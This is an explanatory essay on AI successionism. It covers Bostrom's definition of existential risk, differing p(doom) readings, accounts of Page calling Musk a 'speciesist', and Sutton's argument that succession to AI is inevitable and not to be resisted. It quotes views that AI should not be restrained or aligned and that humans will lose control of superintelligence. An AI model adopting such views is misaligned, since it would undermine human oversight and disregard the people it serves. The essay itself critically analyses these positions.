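# When Arguments About AI Extinction Risk Are Really About Whether Replacing Humans Would Be Bad

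## The difference between predicting that AI displaces humans and judging it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. Most public argument about it is over how likely it is. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. A smaller and less visible part of the argument is over whether AI replacing humanity would be a loss at all.

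A forecast that AI will displace humans is a claim about how likely that outcome is, while a value judgement is a claim about how good or bad it would be. Suppose someone warns that machines will replace us within a few decades, and a colleague answers, "Why would that be bad?" Repeating how fast AI systems are improving and how poorly anyone understands them doesn't answer the question, because that evidence bears only on the forecast. The colleague never disputed the forecast, and may even think displacement is more likely than the first person does. To answer, the first person would have to say what the loss is. It might be the deaths of the people living at the time, the end of the human line, or a universe in which nobody is left who feels anything. The colleague could accept one of these as a loss and reject the others.

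### The terms

Displacement means that AI takes over humanity's place as the most capable and powerful kind of agent, whether or not humans survive. Replacement is displacement after which no humans remain. In a handover, humans deliberately give AI lasting ultimate control and live on under it. These are all events, and a person can predict any of them while dreading it. Successionism is the judgment that it would be acceptable or good for suitable AI to displace or replace humans.

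Humans could hand control to AIs without the AIs seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes something close to this as humanity giving up its "goal-setting ability". People have mostly chosen their own collective goals, even when they believed the goals came from a divine order, but the paper warns that an ideology in favour of letting AIs choose them may soon spread.

Successionists differ in how much they claim. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes a strong form. Its holders regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and possibly its moral superior, so they think it wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values. They would hand over the world "even if that means we go extinct". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions milder successionists, who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open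 to a digital species replacing humanity. The claim that replacement would be acceptable is much weaker than the claim that preventing it would be wrong, and a speaker can defend the first while an opponent attacks the second.

Transhumanism differs from successionism, though the two often appear together. Transhumanists want to transform humans through radical enhancement, merging with machines or uploading minds to computers. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) distinguishes the two views by descent. The transhumanist's posthumans are altered versions of us, while the successionist accepts machines built from scratch with no evolutionary tie to their makers. Torres, a critic of both views, thinks this difference is less comforting than it sounds. Some transhumanists expect ordinary humans to live on beside the enhanced ones, but Torres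 calls this implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the new species and would use up resources it wanted. That objection is a forecast about where transhumanism leads, so a transhumanist can reject it, or accept it with regret, without changing any values.

Successionism is older than the current wave of AI, and its early supporters were open about it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and looked forward to them taking over from humans. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a political split between "Cosmists", who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them.

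### What Bostrom's definition leaves open

The standard definition of "existential risk" does not settle what people who use the phrase are arguing about. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applied the term to a risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) reworded the definition to cover a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...".

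Neither wording mentions *Homo sapiens*. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of our biological species match what we have reason to value. His example is a human population that evolves or modifies itself until it no longer counts as the same species, which he thinks might be very desirable. His definition could also include an advanced AI, since by "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If such an AI outlived every human being, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have gone extinct.

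Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on the other half of the definition, the half about potential, and on what "desirable" means there. Suppose the surviving AIs build a civilisation full of curiosity and affection. Someone who finds that future desirable would not call the outcome an existential catastrophe, but someone who thinks a desirable future must have people in it would. The two colleagues at lunch could both adopt Bostrom's definition and still disagree as much as before.

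Bostrom did not consider every intelligent machine an acceptable successor to humanity. In 2002 he used the word "bangs" for sudden extinctions of intelligent life from Earth, and his examples include a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. Strictly, this example doesn't fit the category, because the calculator is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. It fits better among what he called "shrieks", futures that realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and he lists a flawed superintelligence there too. Bostrom concedes that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In his 2013 paper he argues more generally that what counts as a risk depends on an evaluation, and that a successor species might be intelligent but lack the qualities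 that we have reason to value. Calling the calculator a catastrophe therefore depends on a judgement about its worth.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) sets out one such judgement in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. On her account, intelligence and a high degree of sentience, meaning the capacity for well-being, make humans special among the species now on Earth. If an AI with both replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, that "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". Greaves adds in a footnote that even replacement by an AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. She contrasts the impartial point of view with a partial one that includes special concern for humans, from which the same events can be a disaster.

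In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli complains that writers on the subject rarely specify who "humanity" or "us" covers, and shows how widely the answers differ. Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, includes any new kinds of moral agents that we create. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who writes on the ethics of extinction, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so for her the loss of *Homo sapiens* is always a loss of humanity. Sauchelli approaches the question through metaphysics. If each of us is a biological organism, no electronic AI can be one of us. If each of us is a mind that could in principle run on other hardware, a sufficiently similar AI might be, though Sauchelli doubts that any current system qualifies. Even if a successor did count as one of us, killing eight billion people to replace them would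 be the largest crime in history, whether or not it was classed as an existential catastrophe.

### The same expectations, different values of p(doom)

The ambiguity also affects p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that "doom" generally includes human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, but that the exact scenarios vary and there is no standard method for arriving at the figure. Suppose two researchers both expect conscious AIs to inherit the Earth and the human population to decline peacefully to nothing. If only one of them counts this as doom, their figures could be near opposite ends of the scale even though they expect the same events. A journalist who printed the two figures side by side would wrongly suggest that the researchers disagree about what will happen.

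People who have thought hard about the word "doom" still use it to mean different things. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 people who answered the question about definition did not count disempowerment as doom. A commenter in *I don't really care about preserving status-quo humanity* uses "doom" for a universe populated by AI "with no moral worth", which excludes replacement by AI that has moral worth. In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a LessWrong discussion, participants consider a future in which AIs take the reachable universe and leave humans the solar system. One argues that many people would not call this doom, so someone could put p(doom) at 20% and the chance of existential catastrophe at 90–98%. Another replies that AIs made by humans count as Earth-originating life, so the outcome need not be an existential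 catastrophe in Bostrom's sense either. These are small groups of enthusiasts, so their views cannot show how the wider field uses the word.

Many differences in p(doom) estimates are just disagreements about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments that LeCun and Yampolskiy made in separate interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. More evidence could in principle resolve their disagreement.

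### How a value judgement stays out of sight

Some successionists conceal their view. Samuel writes that they know it is taboo, and that she could attend one of their gatherings only if she agreed to quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers. That is good evidence that people guard their names in front of a reporter, but it doesn't show how many others hide the same opinion. A critic who suspects a particular person of hidden successionism needs more evidence.

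Probably far more often, speakers leave a value unstated because they take it for granted. Koçak and colleagues used a group of language models to break 1,943 conclusions from the podcast into their premises, including unstated premises that the arguments needed. Speakers stated 95.1% of their forecasts but left 42.5% of their evaluative premises, those about what is desirable, unstated, the highest share of any type. The 42.5% figure depends on the models' reconstruction of things nobody said, though two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. Even without this study, one would expect the pattern, because people who warn of extinction rarely add that extinction is bad, and with most audiences they don't need to. The colleague at lunch who gave the warning relied on an unstated value as much as the one who questioned it did.

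A listener can also mistake a value judgment for a forecast. Someone who says "AI is the next step in evolution" may mean that they welcome it, but a listener who hears a prediction may start arguing about dates. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that successionist ideologies will present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Only "inevitable" is a forecast, so an opponent who disputes only that leaves the other two claims unanswered. One commenter in the LessWrong exchange tried to prevent this confusion by explaining that AI systems would probably be better stewards of the cosmos than people, and that this was why the commenter worried about doom but, to a first approximation, not about existential risk.

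Concealment is something a speaker does. A value that nobody asked about, or that a listener misheard, is no proof of bad faith.

### Signs that the dispute is about value

The best sign that a dispute about AI replacing humans is over values is that it continues when both sides accept the same detailed forecast. "AI replaces us" is too vague, because it covers very different futures. The blogger Scott Alexander describes two of them in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In one, AIs and cyborgs with recognisable hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, a machine without consciousness kills everyone and makes paperclips. Alexander had supposed that people who welcome AI successors and people who fear them were divided by an unbridgeable gap in values, but he found that he could take either side, depending on which story was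 closer to the truth. Two people who argue about replacement with different stories in mind are still arguing about what the AIs will be like and whether they will use force.

An evaluative reply to a warning, like the one at lunch, is easier to spot but is weaker evidence of what the speaker values. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on people who would never hurt a child, yet who hear of an existential risk and say that "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive". Yudkowsky thinks they say this because moral feeling fails when the numbers grow too large. Kulveit thinks the risks of AI are painful to think about and that successionist ideas relieve the pain. If either is right, some people reply this way because of the forecast itself, and might stop if the danger receded. A speaker who repeats the answer calmly and can say what would make the successor worth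 having is more likely to mean it than one who shrugs.

The remaining sign is a policy that would stay the same if the forecast changed. Someone who would build advanced AI at full speed whether the chance of replacement were one in a hundred or nine in ten is evidently not relying on the chance being low. That person may be a successionist, or may think that a rival will build the system regardless, so holding back saves nobody. The sign can also mislead about opponents of AI development. In the forum polls, the median respondent considered developing human-level AI unacceptable above a p(doom) of 1%, though only a handful answered that question. Someone with that threshold would oppose development at both 5% and 50% simply because the risk is too high. It is more telling to consider the extreme cases and assume there is no rival. A builder who would continue even if replacement were certain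 has accepted replacement. An opponent who would still object to a successor that posed no risk to living people has some reason other than their safety.

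## Elon Musk, Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

Elon Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the best-known one over whether replacing humans would be bad. Musk warned that machines might destroy humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours his own species. Musk says this is why he helped to found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. A named eyewitness confirms that Page used the word, but the claim that Page would have accepted human extinction comes from Musk. Much of the case for calling Page a successionist depends on that claim.

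### Four accounts of the quarrel

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party he attended that Musk co-hosted in Napa Valley. Musk and Page debated into the small hours while other guests listened and joined in. Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them. He thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking for details, such as why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some life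 forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

Tegmark wasn't neutral. His Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Musk had given it $10 million earlier that year. But Tegmark writes about Page with affection and calls his case eloquent, so he is unlikely to have distorted it out of hostility.

In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe what is evidently the same party, a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. Some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen as the two men talked. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case we were doomed. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist", an insult Musk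 later described as "the last straw". The reporters interviewed two of the guests but don't name them. One may have been Tegmark, so the two accounts may not be independent.

Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023) tells a sharper version in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* and sets it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence, or in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. When Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and saw no reason why consciousness in a machine, if it were possible, would be worth any less. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."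 Isaacson doesn't say in this passage who told him, but Musk is the most likely source, since Isaacson had long and close access to him.

TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Musk first told the story under oath on 28 April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk described a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him most fully. Musk testified that he had asked, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". By his account, Musk called that insane, and Page called him a speciesist.

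### How far the accounts agree

In all four accounts, Musk raises a danger, Page defends a digital future, and Page uses the word. The accounts disagree about the date and the place. The evidence favours 2015, because Tegmark gives an exact day and the Times reporters had spoken to two guests. In *AI Valley* (2025), Gary Rivlin also puts the argument in the summer of 2015. The date matters because Isaacson presents the quarrel as one reason Musk was dismayed to learn, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy the AI laboratory DeepMind. A quarrel in July 2015 can't have contributed to his dismay.

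Musk and Page may have had much the same quarrel more than once. The Ringer (2026), reporting from the courtroom, wrote that Musk described it as happening at Page's home. In a 2023 television interview quoted in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), Musk recalled staying at Page's house in Palo Alto and talking to him late at night about AI safety. Isaacson also writes that Musk brought up the subject almost obsessively during their late-night conversations. Since the two friends argued about it for years, Musk's testimony may describe an exchange that no guest at the party heard.

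Later retellings have confused the accounts further. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* opens with a shortened quotation from Business Insider, which SSC Podcast (2024) reproduces. In the quotation, Musk says he is "pro-human" at the 2015 party, but that line comes from Isaacson, who set it in 2013.

The number of retellings adds little to the evidence, because the interviews, the testimony and probably Isaacson's scene all go back to Musk. Tegmark's account is a real check on Musk's. It confirms the insult and Page's enthusiasm for digital life, but Page never says in it, or in the Times version, that the end of humanity would be fine. The only evidence for that remark is Musk's word, given almost eleven years after the party.

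None of these accounts quotes a reply from Page, and he appears never to have given his own version in public. An earlier remark is weak evidence against the view that he was indifferent to human survival. Thier recalls that in 2014 Page told a TED audience he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Page said Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called that "a worthy goal". But he was praising a friend's company, and he wasn't talking about AI.

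### What the trial added

Musk was suing OpenAI and its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for abandoning the non-profit mission on which they had founded it together. The story about Page helped his case because it gave him an unselfish motive. According to Roytburg's report, he told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes".

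Fortune (2026) reports that Altman testified that he was concerned about Musk's attempts to gain more control over OpenAI, and that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Their testimony is relevant to why Musk acted as he did in OpenAI's early years, but it doesn't address what Page said to him.

Emails that became public through the litigation weaken the claim that the insult created OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk had agreed to Altman's outline for a laboratory by late June, and the party was on 18 July. Page may have used the word in an earlier conversation, but what he said that night can't have started the project. Musk has also given another reason for the end of the friendship. He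 said on a podcast in November 2023 that the break was really over OpenAI, and that the key moment was when he recruited Sutskever, whom Google had wanted to keep (Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*).

The court had no reason to examine the quarrel. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Page wasn't a party to the case, and press reports of the trial mention no testimony from him. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the lawsuit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion, on 18 May 2026. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). The verdict was about OpenAI, so it isn't evidence for or against the story about Page.

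### Forecasts and values in the quarrel

Much of Musk's side of the argument was a forecast he had already made before the party. An extract from Ashlee Vance's May 2015 biography of him, which appears in Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, describes his great fear that Page might be building a fleet of AI-enhanced robots "capable of destroying mankind". Musk thought Page meant well but was too ready to assume that machines would always do what people wanted. In this account Page wants what Musk wants and has misjudged the danger, which is very different from how the testimony portrays him.

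Page was making a forecast too. According to Tegmark, he was almost certain that free digital minds would lead to a good outcome, and Metz and colleagues report that he expected people to merge with the machines. In that case, on Page's view, people may not be lost at all. By the pool, Musk mostly challenged Page's confidence, which was sensible, and better evidence about how AI systems behave could have changed either man's mind.

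But Page also made value judgements. He called digital life desirable and thought life ought to fill the galaxy. If Isaacson is right, Page also asked why it would matter if machines surpassed us, a question we can't answer with evidence about how machines behave.

The claim that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds is less well supported. It comes from a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which cites *Life 3.0* and then says, "Restraining the rise of digital minds would be wrong, Page contended." In Tegmark's account, Page says that leaving digital minds free would almost certainly turn out well. That argument against restraint fails if the prediction is mistaken, whereas someone who thinks restraint is wrong in itself would oppose it even if freedom turned out badly. The essay's reading has some basis, since Page also speaks of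 enslaving digital minds in Tegmark's account, and most people think slavery is wrong whatever its results. But the essay's sentence appears to paraphrase Tegmark, who doesn't have Page put it that way, so it adds no independent evidence of Page's exact position.

In Musk's sworn version, the dispute would survive agreement on the forecast, which is the best test of whether it is about values. The question "What if AI wipes out all humans?" assumes extinction, so if Page really answered that this would be fine, no fact about its likelihood could have resolved the disagreement. We would still need to know what kind of AI he had in mind, because "artificial intelligence survives" could describe a civilisation of happy minds or a machine that feels nothing. Tegmark's version doesn't allow this test, because in it Page doesn't accept that digital life would destroy what people value.

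The insult alone would be weak evidence of Page's values, but he also defended his view for hours and could explain what made digital life worth having. His opposition to slowing AI down is harder to interpret, because he expected AI to go well and nobody reports asking him whether he would still press on if a disaster were as likely as not. Most likely, the two men disagreed about both the danger of AI and the moral status of digital minds. We don't know whether Page would have accepted the death of every human.

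### What the charge of speciesism means

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against animal experiments that he circulated in Oxford. He meant the word to echo "racism". The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued against speciesism. Singer argues that human equality can't depend on equal abilities, because people differ in strength, talent and intelligence. He bases it instead on a principle of equal consideration, under which similar interests count equally whoever has them. Any creature that can suffer or enjoy its life has interests, and the principle applies regardless of species, so a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. Singer doesn't conclude that pigs and people should get the same treatment, or that their lives are equally valuable, since a being that makes plans for its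 future may lose more by dying.

In Tegmark's account, Page extended the charge of speciesism to discrimination based on what a mind is made of. That extension is fair if a silicon mind can feel. But over dinner the same evening, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Singer would need to settle that question first, because if the machines felt nothing, ranking them below people would be no more a prejudice than ranking a stone below a mouse. In Isaacson's version, Page does meet Singer's condition, because he asks about a conscious machine.

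Even if the successors are conscious, equal consideration does not justify wiping anyone out. Billions of living people want to go on living, and the principle counts those interests in full. Saying that their deaths would be fine as long as AI survives gives their interests almost no weight, which is close to what Ryder and Singer objected to. Superior intelligence doesn't justify replacing people either. Singer quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's greater understanding didn't make him lord over other people, and argues that greater intelligence gives humans no right to exploit animals. By the same reasoning, it would give a superintelligence no right to push humans aside, so letting the best intelligence win is closer to what Singer attacked than to what he proposed.

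A peaceful replacement is a harder case. Suppose people have fewer and fewer children until only conscious AIs are left. Some people would mind very much, and their wishes count, but nobody would die early. Singer's principle is of little further help here, because it concerns how to weigh the interests of beings who exist or will exist, not which beings to create. To conclude that the change is good, a successionist needs another premise, most obviously the total version of utilitarianism, on which the best world is the one with the largest sum of well-being. If digital minds could be happier and more numerous than humans, a world of them might be better on that view. Singer himself examined whether a being can be replaced without loss by another that is equally happy, and in early editions of *Practical Ethics* he argued that self-aware beings with plans for the future can't be.

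A person can therefore consistently accept everything Singer says about animals, reject the total view, and oppose replacement. The charge of speciesism defeats the objection that AI successors would matter less simply because they weren't human, but it gives no reason to want them to replace us.

### "What team are you on?"

Musk has publicly accepted the charge. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes him as saying on Fox News in 2023, "Yes, I'm a specist, okay," and asking, "What are you?" On the podcast that Mollman reports, Musk said he had answered Page, "Well, what team are you on Larry?"

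The philosopher Bernard Williams addresses nearly the same question in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He defends partiality towards human beings, arguing that it doesn't depend on humanity being important to the universe, because nothing is. It is enough that human beings are important to one another. He also rejects the comparison with racism. Racists, he argues, seldom give "he's white" as their whole reason and tend to rely on false claims about ability or character, whereas "she's a human being" is accepted as a reason throughout ordinary moral life.

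Near the end, Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and well informed about human history. They conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A moral theorist who has tried to set aside every human prejudice might have to agree with them, and any reluctance to agree might be just one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

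Singer has replied that people ask this question in wars and racial conflicts to make doubt look like treason. A critic can add that Williams is describing our moral habits when he says "she's a human being" works as a reason, and those habits may be unjust. Williams's view also has limits that a slogan about teams can hide. Parents may rescue their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not hurt the stranger's child for their own child's convenience. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to be replaced, but not cruelty to conscious machines.

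Williams and Musk also ask their questions at different points in the argument. Williams asks his only after fixing the facts. He stipulates that his aliens are well informed, so the reader has only to decide whether to side with them. Musk asked Page while the two still disagreed about the facts. Page expected humans and machines to merge, so he could have answered that he saw only one team.

Musk's two replies in Isaacson's account also rest on different grounds. In the "flicker of light" reply he values consciousness, which a universe full of conscious machines would still have. When he says "I am pro-human," he is siding with humans, which gives him reason to object to that universe if it had no people in it. He moved from the first reply to the second when Page pointed out that machines might be conscious. It matters which view he holds because his later statements increasingly treat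 superintelligence as humanity's successor.

### Musk and the "biological boot loader"

On 3 August 2014 Musk posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then is no longer needed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* compares that post with one of 2 April 2025, in which he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". The second post is more certain, and it drops "Hope" and "unfortunately", which had shown that he would regret the outcome. Ginevra Davis, who wrote the essay, suspects that Musk had given up, and also finds something like awe in the second post. But dropping the regret doesn't mean he approved, and a year later he was still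 telling a jury about the dangers of AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he compared AI to a "very smart child" whom you can't control once it grows up, but in whom you can instil values such as honesty.

On 5 October 2026 Musk also changed his evaluation, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition" for a biological boot loader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) said that he had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about AI safety. The post started a wider argument about handing control to AI, which continued into November.

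Musk's post may mean that he had come round to the view he attributes to Page, that superintelligence reaching the stars is a success whether or not any humans are left to see it. He may instead have meant only that, if humanity's role is to be a boot loader for superintelligence, we should at least hope to load something magnificent. A person could say that and still wish for a different role. The post also fits a future in which humans survive and travel to the stars too, which would agree with his long-standing plans for Mars and with the concern about safety.

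His business interests are another reason for caution. SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired his AI company xAI before the trial, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) mentions, and was planning to sell shares to the public. Because he sells both rockets and AI, he has an obvious interest in describing AI in space as humanity's great achievement. This makes the post weaker evidence of a considered change in his values, although it doesn't show that he was insincere. The phrase itself doesn't rule out any of these readings, because it leaves open whether any humans are alive when superintelligence reaches the stars.

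Musk said more about the fate of humans in an interview with Isaacson for *The Builders*, a podcast broadcast on 20 October 2026. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version, he accepts that the threat to human existence is still real, but argues that since no one person can stop the race, it is better to take part and try to steer. He expects humans to lose all ability to give a system orders once it is thousands or millions of times more intelligent than they are. He doubts that it would care to rule humans, and thinks it would probably treat them much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting boundaries and otherwise leaving them alone. He hopes that an AI built to seek truth and be curious would find a human civilisation more interesting than an empty universe, and so preserve it.

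Musk is forecasting that AI will displace humans without replacing them. Humans would lose control whether or not they chose to give it up, so this isn't quite a handover. His comparison with chimpanzees is less comforting than he seems to intend, because human activity has made them an endangered species. He had described the same hope to Isaacson in 2023, so at least that part of his view is stable.

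By October 2026, Musk accepted much of what Page had reportedly told him by the pool, including that humans wouldn't remain in charge and that digital minds left to themselves might turn out well. He remained more worried than Page had been, and in the interview he still treated human survival as part of a good outcome. He proposed that humans would be protected by a superintelligence finding us interesting.

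## Richard Sutton's case for succession to AI

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has for more than a decade defended a view of digital life similar to Larry Page's. Page has never set out his view in public, but much of what Sutton has said survives in slides, abstracts and a full interview transcript. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring a reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that AI methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

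Sutton predicts that AI will take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence, a change he calls "succession", and he thinks people should be proud of it. He often makes this forecast and this value judgement in the same speech.

### Sutton's talks from 2015 to 2026

Sutton held most of this view by 2015. In *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides for a talk that year, he divided the history of life on Earth into an "Age of Replicators", when things that copy themselves are most prominent, and an "Age of Design", when designed things are. He thought human-level AI had about a 90% chance of eventually arriving, and not a higher one because humanity might destroy itself first. He warned that some AIs would be outside human control and that "conventional humans will be less important". He advised sharing power with the AIs, starting with "Lose your sense of entitlement" and then "Include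 AIs in your circle of empathy".

Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a starker passage from a 2015 talk, which may be a different one. Sutton supposed that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He thereby shifted from the killing to the succession, which could happen without anybody killing humans. A listener could agree that being succeeded isn't so bad and still think the killing would be an atrocity.

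According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton told a Toronto conference in June 2023 that people might treat some AIs as citizens instead of tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. The next month, in a Shanghai keynote called "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin. He told the magazine's reporter that biological extinction is "not the point", because humanity's understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

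He has repeated the main points since then, in Singapore in June 2025, in Shanghai that September and, two weeks later, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk at UCLA on 10 February, Sutton again urged people to embrace AI as the next step in the development of the universe. But he doesn't discuss succession in every talk. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes an MIT lecture about how to build an AI that keeps learning from experience, and doesn't mention what should happen to humans afterwards.

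Sutton's timetable has hardly changed, though he now thinks an early arrival less likely. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving. 金 (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, reports that in July 2026 he gave a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 that people would understand intelligence at a deep level. These are nearly the same event for Sutton, who had defined creating human-level AI as understanding intelligence well enough to build it. Over the same period, he went from saying "very probably" to saying "inevitable".

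He has also begun to sound more reassuring about the future of humans. In July 2026 he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory, Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, one of the firm's partners asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, and predicted that the world would become more interesting for them. This doesn't contradict his slides, since humans could become less important without becoming irrelevant. He had also been talking to his interviewers about investing that day, which gave him a reason not to dwell on human extinction.

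### The four steps to "inevitable"

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton gave his case for inevitability in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
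4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented, is "sort of inevitable".

There is no world authority today, but Sutton's argument also requires that this remain true and that it prevent anyone from halting AI development. Countries that agree on little else have sometimes reached narrow agreements, such as the one to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because industry had substitutes for those chemicals, while a government that gives up superintelligence has no obvious substitute for it. Sutton makes this point better in his 2015 slides than in his interview, writing that there is "too much value, too many independent actors". In his reply, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the commentator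 Zvi Mowshowitz refuses to accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

Sutton also advocates the lack of central control that he predicts. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him telling his Singapore audience, "We just have to resist the calls for centralised control." It isn't dishonest to predict an outcome and work for it. But if people have to resist central control, it must be a real possibility, so the first step of his argument is less certain than he told Patel.

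Sutton expects researchers to understand intelligence because he sees people as biological machines that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer. Given enough time, he is probably right. But his argument hardly depends on this, because engineers can train a system that outperforms them without knowing how it does so, and such a system could gain power before anyone understood it.

Sutton has good reasons for thinking that intelligence can go beyond the human level. Designers can use materials that evolution never had, try out changes much faster, and make large jumps where evolution gets stuck on a design that no small change improves. This shows that superintelligence is possible, but whether every developer will go on to build it depends on whether anyone can make them stop, so this step of his argument relies on the first.

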